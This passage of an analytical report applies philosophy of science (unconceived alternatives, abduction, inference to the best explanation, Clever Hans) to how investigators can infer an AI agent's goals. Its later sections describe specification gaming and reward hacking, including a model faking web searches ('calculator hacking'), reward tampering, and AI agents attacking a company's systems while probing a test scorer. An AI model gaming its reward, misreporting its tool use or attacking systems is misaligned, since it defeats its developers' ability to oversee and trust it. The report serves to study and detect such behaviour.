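Ruhmkorff replies that the historical cases show that individuals are bad at noticing alternatives, not that the range of alternatives is large. If people often fail to notice tigers, it does not follow that there are always tigers around. Stanford's sample is also biased, because he looked at theories that scientists later replaced, and nearly all of their replacements will be theories that nobody had thought of when scientists accepted the originals. His cases are successive attempts to explain the same phenomena, so at most one could be true. The record would look the same if each field had only a few plausible theories. Past failures would then be encouraging. If heredity had only five plausible theories, refuting four would give biologists more reason to believe the fifth.

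This is a strong objection to steps 4 and 5, but it does not justify eliminative inference. Ruhmkorff concedes that scientists need some reason to think a theory has no other rivals if they are to believe it fully because its known rivals have failed, and that realists have not given such a reason.

Novick and Scholl try to supply something like it. They show that other biologists were unenthusiastic about pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it explained more than any earlier theory but called it "hypothetical throughout", since nobody had shown that gemmules existed. Novick and Scholl argue that biologists want independent evidence that a cause exists and can produce the effect, which they get by detecting the cause, isolating it and intervening on it.

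In 1944, Oswald Avery's group reported that DNA from a disease-causing strain of bacteria could turn a harmless strain into the harmful type, and that the change was heritable. Skeptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. The group showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein abolished the effect, and purified its extracts to no more than 0.02 percent protein. At a 1954 symposium, a skeptic still proposed that DNA merely protected an active protein. Unconceived alternatives therefore remained possible, but any such alternative had to accompany the DNA and lose its effect when the enzyme was added. Novick and Scholl admit that their standard protects only claims about what a cause can do. It doesn't protect claims that the cause is responsible for a particular effect, because an unknown cause might produce the same effect.

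### Turning the argument on philosophy

Moti Mizrahi objects that Stanford's argument undermines itself. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their own theories. If Stanford's induction is sound, the same reasoning should make us doubt present philosophical theories, including Stanford's claim that we shouldn't believe our best scientific theories. Sterpetti answers that Mizrahi's parallel argument is itself philosophy, so it defeats itself and doesn't threaten Stanford's. In *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford's New Induction over the History of Science*, Mizrahi replies that he doesn't endorse the parallel argument and claims only that anyone who accepts Stanford's argument must accept it too. Mizrahi is right about the logic, since a person can show that a view has an absurd consequence without believing it. But his objection works only if philosophy and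 science are similar enough, and it offers no reason to trust a list of hypotheses.

Sterpetti also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on history. Nobody can give an example of an unconceived alternative, because giving one would make it conceived. He therefore argues that whoever claims a theory is true must show that it has no unconceived rivals. If they can't, he says, we have reason to believe that it has some. Mizrahi objects that this demands certainty, a standard few claims to knowledge could meet. Sterpetti's last step also goes too far, since failing to prove that there are no rivals is not evidence that there are any. A weaker version avoids Mizrahi's objection by requiring only that anyone who says a surviving hypothesis is probably true have some reason to think that the hypotheses considered probably included the true one.

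### When a fruitless search is evidence

One possible reason to trust a hypothesis is that people have looked hard for others and found none. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger analyse this reasoning in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They had string theory in mind, which physicists defend partly on the ground that nobody has found a good alternative. They prove that a fruitless search raises the probability of the surviving theory if we are unsure how many rivals exist, and if more rivals would make the theory less probable and a fruitless search less likely. The search must also bear on the theory only through what it indicates about the number of rivals. They point out that a search might fail because the problem is hard, even if rivals exist.

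An example shows how much this matters. Suppose investigators have one surviving candidate goal. They think it equally likely that no unlisted goal fits their evidence and that three do, each as probable as the survivor. Before any search, the survivor's probability is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼, or 62.5 percent. Let $s$ be the chance that a search would miss all three goals if they existed. If $F$ is the event that the search finds nothing, then

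$$P(\text{survivor is true} \mid F) = \frac{\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot s \cdot \frac14}{\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot s} = \frac{1 + s/4}{1 + s}$$

| Chance $s$ that the search misses the unlisted goals | Probability of the survivor after a fruitless search |
| --- | --- |
| 100 percent (nobody really looked) | 62.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 64.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 93.2 percent |

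Stanford's history is, in effect, evidence that $s$ is high for fundamental science. His claim that the range of alternatives is unbounded is an even stronger objection, because failing to find a rival is informative only to investigators who are unsure how many rivals exist. Those certain that the number was endless would learn nothing from it. But if plausible rivals may be few, as Ruhmkorff suggests, a failed search can provide some evidence.

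### Goals of AI agents

The philosophers above were writing about natural science, so the comparison with AI is this report's own. Someone investigating an agent has several advantages over Darwin. One is that developers know the training objective and often much of the training data, whereas Darwin could not look up how heredity came to work as it does. This knowledge rules out goals that would have scored badly in training, such as "go left" in the corridor, but it leaves every goal that would have scored well. Mallen and Shlegeris described three very different agents that could do equally well in the same training.

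Investigators can also intervene, as Avery's group did. They could train a new agent in corridors without a lamp. If it behaved differently, they would learn that the lamp matters in this kind of training. But the new agent might have learned a different goal, so it is better to experiment on the original agent. If they hid each object in the corridor in turn, they would find that hiding the lamp changed where the agent went, even if none of them had suspected the lamp. They would still know this if they later changed their minds about what the agent wants. Novick and Scholl's caveat applies here too, since the lamp's influence wouldn't show that the agent has no other goals.

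One reply to Stanford's argument is that a scientific community eventually finds the alternatives that individuals miss. This assumes that the object of study stays the same long enough, as heredity did in the 76 years between Darwin's proposal of gemmules and Avery's identification of DNA as the genetic material. The reply is weaker for AI agents, because developers often replace a model within months, and its successor may have learned different goals.

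Background knowledge also helps less with hypotheses about an AI agent's goals. Ruhmkorff cites the philosopher Richard Boyd's view that only a few theories are ever plausible, because a new theory has to fit what scientists have already established. That is reasonable for chemistry, but there is no comparable body of knowledge about what goals a neural network can learn. A learned goal need not resemble any that a person or animal has had.

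Stanford's historical induction carries over least well, because researchers have studied the goals of trained agents for only a short time. Repeating it would require many cases in which somebody accepted a goal from a list of candidates and later work established the true one. Developers have a record of trained systems behaving in ways that nobody foresaw, but like Stanford's sample, it leaves out the times when the list was complete.

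Researchers can, however, get evidence that historians of science cannot. They can train a goal into an agent, give the agent to colleagues who don't know the goal, and see how often the colleagues list that goal among their hypotheses. This would give an estimate of $s$, the chance that a search misses the agent's actual goal. The estimate would probably be too low, because somebody had to think of each planted goal before planting it.

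## Where hypotheses come from: abduction and the logic of discovery

Before anyone can test the hypothesis that an agent is walking to a lamp, someone has to think of it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked on this step for more than fifty years. He believed it was a kind of inference and named it abduction. Later philosophers disagreed about whether there could be a method for thinking of hypotheses.

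### Peirce's schema

Abduction is reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, part of a 1903 lecture series, Peirce gave it roughly this form:

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In the 20 corridor trials, the agent went to the door's side only 11 times. An agent that wanted the door and made 10 percent errors would do that badly in about one experiment in 17,000, so the result should surprise anyone who thought the agent wanted the door. If the agent were walking to the lamp, its choices would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that the lamp is its goal.

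In 1958, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that this reasoning can't produce the idea of the lamp, because whoever writes "if the agent were walking to the lamp" has already thought of it. An investigator can use the schema to recommend a hypothesis but not to come up with one. This conflicts with Peirce's claim elsewhere that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas.

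Peirce saw the difficulty himself, writing in the same passage that nobody can conjecture A until "its entire content is already present" in the premise. He thought new material must ultimately come from "the uncontrolled part of the mind", because a series of controlled acts has to start somewhere. In later writings he gave a large role to a human instinct for guessing well. People may have such an instinct about familiar things, but nobody has shown that they have one about neural networks.

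Frankfurt also considered a more modest reading, in which abduction selects the hypotheses that deserve a test from those people have already thought of. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, and a filter that passes all of them is of little use. Igor Douven answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* that a hypothesis can entail a fact without satisfactorily explaining it, and that only a handful of hypotheses may satisfactorily explain it. For example, a hypothesis that simply lists the agent's 20 choices entails all of them without explaining any. On Douven's reading, the schema is a reasonable way to sort hypotheses, but people still have to come up with them.

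### Discovery and justification

Many twentieth-century philosophers concluded that the origin of hypotheses was outside the scope of philosophy. Hans Reichenbach coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in 1938. According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, he wanted to distinguish how a theory actually developed from its rational reconstruction, an orderly account of the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. His daydream belongs to the context of discovery, while the evidence chemists later gathered by counting compounds belongs to the context of justification.

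Karl Popper drew the line more sharply in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He thought that how a new idea occurs to someone, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, might interest psychologists but was irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge, which concerns only how to test the idea. William Whewell had written in 1840 that every discovery begins with "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin", but that such thoughts come only to prepared minds. He compared the fact that prompts such a thought to the spark that fires a gun "already loaded and pointed".

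Popper was right that how someone came up with a single candidate goal doesn't affect how well it fits the evidence. If one investigator proposes the lamp after a daydream and another after a month of careful study, the likelihood is $0.9^{20}$ for both. But investigators who accept a goal because its listed rivals have failed are also relying on the list to include the true goal, and how they made the list affects whether it does. "Reach the door" would deserve more trust if its rivals had come from a full inventory of the things in the corridor than if its only rival had been the first one that came to mind.

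### Did anyone need a logic of discovery?

Norwood Russell Hanson tried to revive Peirce's idea in the 1950s. In his more cautious version of the schema, a scientist infers from surprising phenomena only that some *type* of hypothesis is worth working out, because a hypothesis of that type would explain them. He claimed that Johannes Kepler had discovered the elliptical orbit of Mars this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* reports wide agreement that Kepler did not. Critics also raised Frankfurt's two objections against Hanson, that the schema lets too many hypotheses through and that it doesn't explain how anyone conceives of one.

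Laudan (1981), in *Why was the logic of discovery abandoned?*, described the confusion over the logic of discovery. Hanson championed it, but the method he offered was for evaluating hypotheses. Reichenbach dismissed discovery but defended a rule for finding regularities in nature. Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, denied that such a logic exists.

Laudan attributes the abandonment of the logic of discovery to a change in what people expected of science. Many early modern writers thought that science should give certain knowledge. Testing a hypothesis's predictions can't provide certainty, because false hypotheses can make true predictions, so these writers wanted a method of discovery that would also guarantee its results. In the nineteenth century, scientists gave up on certainty and settled for testing predictions. A hypothesis's origin then no longer affected its standing,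 and philosophers lost their main reason for wanting a logic of discovery. More recent historical work complicates this account, since some eighteenth-century writers already relied on testing predictions, and earlier ones claimed less certainty than his explanation requires.

If Laudan is roughly right, philosophers gave up on a logic of discovery because they no longer needed one, not because anyone had proved it hopeless. He also proposed a "context of pursuit" between the contexts of discovery and justification, in which scientists decide which ideas are worth working on. Reichenbach's scheme had no obvious place for this. As Laudan reads him, a rational reconstruction keeps only what bears on whether a hypothesis is true, and drops a scientist's other reasons, however sensible. Peirce's schema fits best in the context of pursuit, as a reason to spend time testing a hypothesis.

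### Discovery as search

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in 1973 that scientific discovery has a logic, in the sense that some ways of searching are better than others. He treated a discovery as the solution to a problem with a starting state, a goal state, and operators that turn one state into another. These define a space of possible states, usually far too large to search completely. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, steer the search toward promising parts of the space. They don't guarantee a solution, but they find one faster than blind trial and error.

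Simon and his colleagues built programs on this principle. One of them, BACON, looks for laws in tables of numbers, using rules such as these:

- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity is constant, report it as a law.

Three planets are enough to illustrate the rules. Here $D$ is a planet's distance from the sun, as a multiple of Earth's distance, and $P$ is the length of its year in Earth years.

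| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun, $D$, and its orbital period, $P$, rise together, so the program computes $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$, which rises as $D/P$ falls. It then multiplies $D/P$ by $D^2/P$ to get $D^3/P^2$, which is constant. The program reaches Kepler's third law of planetary motion without an inspired guess at any step.

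However, somebody had already chosen distance and period as the table's columns. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that such programs can't determine for themselves which data are relevant or what form of law to look for. Carl Hempel similarly objected in 1985 that a computer is confined to the concepts in the language its programmers gave it. So Simon showed that part of discovery is methodical, the part after someone has chosen the concepts. That is still useful for anyone who wants to enumerate candidate goals mechanically.

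### The best of a bad lot

Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, which starts after the hypotheses have been proposed. The rule is that, given some evidence and several candidate explanations, one should infer that the best of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the discovery of Neptune as an example. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus departed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each decided that an unknown planet was a better explanation than an error in Newton's theory, and astronomers then found the planet.

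Le Verrier later tried the same reasoning on Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and wrongly inferred that unseen matter lay closer to the sun. He had probably chosen the best explanation available to him. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity, which nobody could have proposed in 1859.

Peter Lipton, the rule's best-known defender, described it as two filters. Background beliefs first reduce the possible explanations to a short list of plausible ones, and scientists then choose the best explanation on the list. In the corridor example, the lamp explanation did not pass the first filter.

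Bas van Fraassen's 1989 objection targets this gap. The rule has us infer that an explanation is true because it beats the others we have thought of, but it may be only "the best of a bad lot". To trust the rule, we would have to believe that we are somehow predisposed to think of the true explanation, and he saw no reason to believe this. Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives suggests that we have no such predisposition.

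Lipton replied in 1993, suggesting among other things adding the catch-all hypothesis, which guarantees that the list contains a true one. Douven answers that the catch-all is too uninformative to compete as an explanation.

Van Fraassen allows, at least for argument's sake, that scientists reliably rank the theories in front of them. Lipton's more interesting reply is that this undercuts van Fraassen's own argument, because reliable ranking depends on background theories that are mostly true, and scientists got those theories by picking the best from earlier lots. So the earlier lots must often have contained the truth, and scientists are better at thinking of it than van Fraassen admits.

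This argument has some force for mature sciences, where judging a new theory draws on a great deal of established theory, but much less for the goals of AI agents. To rank "reach the door" above "go right", the investigators needed only an assumed error rate and some multiplication. They could do this perfectly without knowing anything about what goals training tends to produce, so their skill at ranking hypotheses is little evidence of their skill at listing them.

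Other defenders weaken the rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton suggested accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but nobody has a general criterion for what counts as good enough. "Reach the door" would fail any sensible criterion, but it would have passed if the lamp had happened to stand beside the door in nearly every trial. Theo Kuipers proposed concluding only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. Even that conclusion would have misled the corridor investigators, because neither of their listed goals was closer to the truth than the other.

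People's sense that they have found a good explanation is an unreliable but sometimes useful guide to what is true. Douven cites experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated how likely the event was, and others in which people grossly overrated simple explanations. The second bias would favor attributing a single goal to an agent over a mixture, such as the grid-walking model's pull toward both its target and a useless key. But in experiments by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, participants who gave explanatory considerations more weight tended to judge probabilities more accurately.

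### Which kinds of abduction could reach the lamp

Abduction as Peirce and Hanson described it starts from a surprise, and the corridor investigators may not have had one. They compared two goals, got 98.8 percent for the door, and could have stopped there, satisfied. Thomas Kuhn thought that only people who know "with precision" what to expect notice anomalies. If the investigators had written down "about 18 out of 20" beforehand, the result of 11 would have surprised them.

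They could next try either of two kinds of abduction, which Gerhard Schurz and Lorenzo Magnani, among others, distinguish. Selective abduction chooses a hypothesis from those already known, as a doctor does when diagnosing a familiar disease. Creative abduction introduces a new one, as medical researchers do when they first describe a disease. Selecting from "reach the door" and "go right" can't lead to the lamp, but selecting from a longer list could, for example if the laboratory kept a record of things that earlier agents had unexpectedly followed and "lights" was in it.

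Hanson's kind of inference would take the investigators further without any such record. Suppose the agent is following something that changes sides. From the agent's choices, they can infer that this thing was at the left end in 11 particular trials and at the right end in the other 9. They don't know what it is, but like Adams and Le Verrier, they know where to look. They can search their notes for anything that was at the inferred end in every trial.

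A program could do this too. It would take a column for every recorded feature of the 20 trials and look for one that matches the agent's choices. An irrelevant feature that changes sides at random would match all 20 with a probability of $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Even with 1,000 such columns, the chance of any false match is about 0.1 percent. The lamp would stand out, provided that somebody had recorded its position. The investigators had, because they placed it themselves, but they would have had no column for a draft from a ventilation shaft.

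Analogy might also produce hypotheses. Anyone who has watched moths around a porch light could wonder whether the agent is doing something similar. Mary Hesse, who studied analogies in science, was most interested in properties that one thing has and the other might share, because these suggest experiments. Here the investigators might test whether the agent prefers the brighter of two lamps. But the psychologist Kevin Dunbar found that working scientists rarely draw analogies between radically different domains, which is discouraging if the goals of neural networks are radically different from anything familiar.

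The lamp is an easy case, because the investigators already had the concept of a lamp and only needed to connect it with the agent's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether there is a sharp line between selecting a hypothesis, modifying a known one and making a radically new one. Suppose the agent actually goes to whichever end has a certain combination of brightness and texture that people have no word for, and the lamp happened to produce that combination in all 20 trials. The search through the notes would still return "go to the lamp" with a perfect score. The investigators would again have the best of a bad lot, and would have no reason to suspect it until they saw the agent walk away from a lamp.

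## Candidates read off the training objective: the specification gaming record

Developers can list some candidate goals without an inspired guess, because they know what they wanted the agent to do and have the program that calculated its reward. The list can start with the intended goal and the literal reward. Anyone who reads the scoring program carefully can then ask what else would have earned a high score.

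Suppose the corridor's scoring program gives a reward of 1 when a pressure pad in front of the blue door registers a weight. The intended goal is still "reach the door", but the literal reward suggests two others, "press the pad" and "make the program record a 1". All three would have earned full marks in training. Moving the pad away from the door would separate the first two. "Make the program record a 1" would lead to different behavior only if the agent could get at the program or its records. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind call such interference reward tampering in *Specification gaming* (2020). They imagine a traffic system that scores well when its users' preferences are satisfied. It could give drivers useful directions or nudge them toward destinations that are easier to reach.

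### Loopholes in the wording

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, all from systems much weaker than today's. In one of the best-known examples, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

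Someone who read the rules beforehand could have listed this agent's apparent goal, because the rules reward hitting targets. Predicting the circling would have been harder, since it depended on where the targets stood and how quickly they came back. But investigators only need to list the goal. If they had listed both "finish the race" and "hit targets", a few minutes of watching the boat would have given them reason to favor "hit targets".

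Krakovna and colleagues blame the boat's behavior on poor reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps on the way to the final outcome so that it learns faster. Shaping is harmless if it is potential-based. The designer assigns each position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

(This version weights early and late rewards equally.) The rewards add up to zero whenever the agent returns to its starting position, so it gains nothing by going in circles. The boat's targets broke this rule because the boat was rewarded for hitting three of them on every lap of the lagoon.

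Simple arithmetic can reveal such loops. Suppose the corridor's developers add 0.1 for every step toward the door, and a run ends at the door or after 100 moves. An agent that starts five steps away earns 5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.5 by walking straight there. If it steps right and left for the whole run, it earns 50 × 0.1 = 5, so "keep taking steps toward the door" belongs on the list before training starts. Subtracting 0.1 for every step away from the door would reduce the reward for pacing to zero and leave the reward for walking straight there at 1.5.

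In another case, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching it, and the agent flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily miss one of these conditions. Copying the reward as written onto the list of candidate goals is much easier than specifying them all, and the candidate "get the bottom face high" would have covered the flipping.

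So a list with just the intended goal and the literal reward does well on these two cases. The designers were surprised because they had not considered that the agent might pursue the literal reward instead of the intended goal. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. "Get the literal reward" would still be on the list, but investigators would find it harder to predict how the agent would pursue it.

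### Bugs that nobody knew about

Programmers trained a simulated robot to walk, but it learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. A flaw in the simulator's physics made this possible, so reading the reward would not have revealed the behavior.

"Get the literal reward" would have covered this robot too, but only in the way that the catch-all hypothesis covers everything. Investigators who don't know about the bug will expect a robot to walk whether it has this goal or the intended one, so the two candidates have the same likelihood. They won't have predicted the sliding from either candidate, although one of them may be true.

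Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases also matter outside simulators. The designers of their traffic system might assume that the road network's software has no security holes. They would probably never write this assumption down, because it is the sort of detail that "simply never occurred to the designer". Engineers thus face a version of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. They can at least search a simulator for bugs before training begins, though they will miss some.

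### Biases in the scorer

Instead of writing the reward by hand, many designers now ask people to judge the agent's behavior and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgments. In one early experiment, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. Someone reading the reward would propose "do what the evaluator approves of" as the agent's goal. If they also asked what the evaluator could see, they might add "look as if you are grasping the object".

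What happened at OpenAI would have been much harder to foresee. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the word "goblin" was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personality options. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, so Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

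OpenAI had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others for the same task. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher. OpenAI writes that it had "unknowingly" given high rewards for metaphors with creatures. Its published instructions for the personality ask for playful language and don't mention creatures, so a reader could have listed "be playful" as a candidate goal but had no reason to list "mention goblins".

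Developers could also test a scorer before training, as well as read it. They could run the same comparison for every common word and see which ones get higher scores. With 20,000 words and a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, about 1,000 words would be flagged by chance. "Goblin" would be somewhere on a very long list, and being on it wouldn't show that the model would pick up the habit. OpenAI had a much easier search because users and employees had already noticed the word.

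The habit also appeared outside the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions increased with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which some of the model's own outputs became examples for further training. Its researchers found many goblins and gremlins in the example data for GPT-5.5, and a wider search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Investigators who read only the scoring rules can miss habits that a model picks up from text written by earlier models.

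### Calculator hacking and the Hugging Face attack

Another habit of an OpenAI model, "calculator hacking", is harder to classify. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The habit appeared with GPT-5.1, and they call it a new form of reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming in reinforcement learning. If the scoring rule gave credit for any use of the browser, someone reading the rule could have listed "use the browser, whether or not it helps" as a candidate goal, as with the boat's targets. If the credit came from a fault in the training software, the case would belong with the sliding robot.

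Even after OpenAI had listed the behavior, its researchers underestimated how common it would be. Williams and colleagues estimated its frequency in GPT-5.4 by having the model continue old conversations, and recorded their forecast before looking at the real figure. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They would have come much closer by assuming the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 11.0. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real product.

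After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Anyone reading the objective would quickly think of stealing the answers, and might well not consider other motives.

### Predicting an exploit that is already on the list

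Reinforcement learning seems to make gaming more likely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. R1-Zero, the one trained with reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the scoring substantially more often than V3. This is only one pair of models, but it is a reason to give the literal reward a higher prior as the goal of agents trained this way. Investigators still can't predict from this result which loophole an agent will use, or whether it will find one.

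In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when an agent will start exploiting a loophole that its developers already know about. They trained small language models on coding problems in 325 runs, using environments with two known loopholes and a detector for their use. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers exploit the loophole. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. Onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem, and varied even between runs with identical settings.

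Their simulator doesn't model the network's weights. For each coding problem it keeps three probabilities, that the model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It then repeats two operations:

1. Draw a batch of imaginary answers according to the current probabilities.
2. Adjust the probabilities according to what came up, including those for other problems, since a hack that works on one problem makes hacking more likely elsewhere.

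Deng and colleagues fitted the rules for the adjustment to 10 runs of a small model, then used them to estimate the typical onset in 8 training set-ups for a larger one. These estimates were off by 11.3 percent. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5 percent, because an average of so few runs is noisy.

The number of sampled answers matters partly because training can reward only what the model tries. If a model hacks a problem 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one hack among 16 answers is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15 percent. Among 64 answers it is about 47 percent. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers makes hacking start earlier.

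Investigators could use forecasts like these to set priors for the exploits already on their list, but not to find new ones. The simulator has a category for hacks only because somebody knew about the two loopholes and wrote a detector for them. It would presumably label an unforeseen exploit "something else", or a correct answer if the exploit also fooled the checker.

### What the collection leaves out

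A case gets into a collection of specification gaming only if somebody notices it and judges it unwanted. Krakovna and colleagues place these cases on a spectrum with welcome surprises, such as the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished experts in its second game against Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to draw the line. An agent that games its reward while appearing to do the job is missing from the record. Rare failures are missing too. As Williams and colleagues note, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of a million; the chance is a little under 10 percent.

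The collection also omits loopholes that designers found by reading the objective, because they closed them in advance and had nothing to report. If designers had closed 540 loopholes this way and missed the 60 in the 2020 collection, they would have anticipated 90 percent of the total. If they had closed only 6, they would have anticipated 9 percent. The collection would look the same in both cases, so it has the same bias as Stanford's sample of theories.

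Hindsight also makes the sorting by foreseeability less reliable. Flipping the Lego block looks obvious to anyone who knows that the agent did it, and nobody has given new readers only the reward and asked them which candidates they would list. This experiment would be easy to run on old cases, as long as the readers had never heard of them.

OpenAI has come closest to a fair test of whether such a list is complete. Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 ChatGPT responses. An audit of real conversations after the release found none, so their list of 20 types appears to have been complete down to that frequency. This result depends on their assumption that the audit would catch any new type that occurred at least ten times in some 700,000 responses. It covers only one model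 in ordinary chat, and the list contains behaviors, such as lying about tools, rather than goals.

Even a flawless objective leaves room for goal misgeneralization, as DeepMind (2022) points out, so reading the objective can fail there too.

### Habits and goals

A reward may also produce a habit without a goal behind it. OpenAI calls the goblins a "tic", which fits what it observed. A model with the habit uses creature metaphors when it is already writing playfully, while a model with the goal of mentioning goblins would also create opportunities to do so, for example by steering a conversation about tax law toward folklore. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction that OpenAI added to Codex, which bans mentioning goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. If a model kept looking for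 excuses to call them relevant, that would be some evidence of a goal. OpenAI has reported how often its models mentioned goblins, but those figures aren't enough to distinguish a habit from a goal.

If reward carves grooves into an agent, as Turner describes, we would expect many such habits. The boat may have had one too. Either a goal of hitting targets or a habit of turning the wheel a certain way in that lagoon would explain its circling, and both would have earned the same score as long as the targets stayed where they were. OpenAI's post describes the boat only with the targets in their usual places. Moving the three targets to the other side of the lagoon would have distinguished between the two explanations.

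## Candidates read off correlated cues in the training data

Even if the corridor's reward has no loopholes, the agent may learn to go right because the door was at the right end in every training run. To find this candidate, investigators have to search the training runs, not the scoring program, for anything else that was present whenever the agent earned its reward. In 1904, a psychologist in Berlin solved a case of this kind involving a trained horse.

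### Clever Hans

Mr. von Osten spent four years teaching his horse Hans arithmetic, reading and music, using a counting frame and rewarding correct answers with bread and carrots. Hans answered mostly by tapping a front foot. He seemed to do sums, spell words and know the calendar, even for strangers when his owner was away, which made fraud unlikely. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) recounts how Pfungst and his colleagues found the explanation.

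A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse Hans in September 1904. They concluded that nobody was helping him on purpose. They also excluded unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", because the circus manager knew the signals that trainers use and would have noticed one even if the questioner gave it unintentionally. The commission did not test for unfamiliar signs. Stumpf had in mind something like a faint whisper through the nose. He didn't expect a movement, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see what the circus manager had missed.

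The commission came close to running the decisive experiment. In five trials, one man gave Hans a number and left, and then von Osten, who didn't know the number, asked Hans to calculate with it. Hans nearly always tapped the number itself instead of the answer. The commission could partly excuse these failures, because in two of the trials the first man had mistakenly told Hans to repeat the number.

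Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the experiment properly that autumn. He alternated questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. For example, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans, so neither knew the sum. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders and compared the trials in which Hans could see the questioner with those in which he couldn't.

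| Test | Help available | Help removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading numerals (questioner knew the answer or not) | 98 percent correct of 42 | 8 percent correct of 49 |
| Adding two numbers (questioner knew the answer or not) | 29 correct of 31 | 3 correct of 31 |
| Questions with blinders (Hans saw the questioner or not) | 89 percent correct of 56 | 6 percent correct of 35 |

After the first two tests, Pfungst knew that Hans was getting help but not what kind. He listed the senses through which a signal could arrive (sight, hearing, smell and touch) and added "another still unknown sense" as a catch-all. By listing senses rather than particular signals, he could rule out a whole class of signals without having thought of any of them. He was lucky to start with sight, the sense Hans was using.

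Pfungst needed large blinders to be sure Hans couldn't see. With a smaller pair, he couldn't tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered around the edge, and Hans answered 72 percent of those correctly. If Pfungst had counted them as trials without sight, Hans would have seemed to answer about half of all questions correctly without seeing anyone, and sight would have looked unnecessary.

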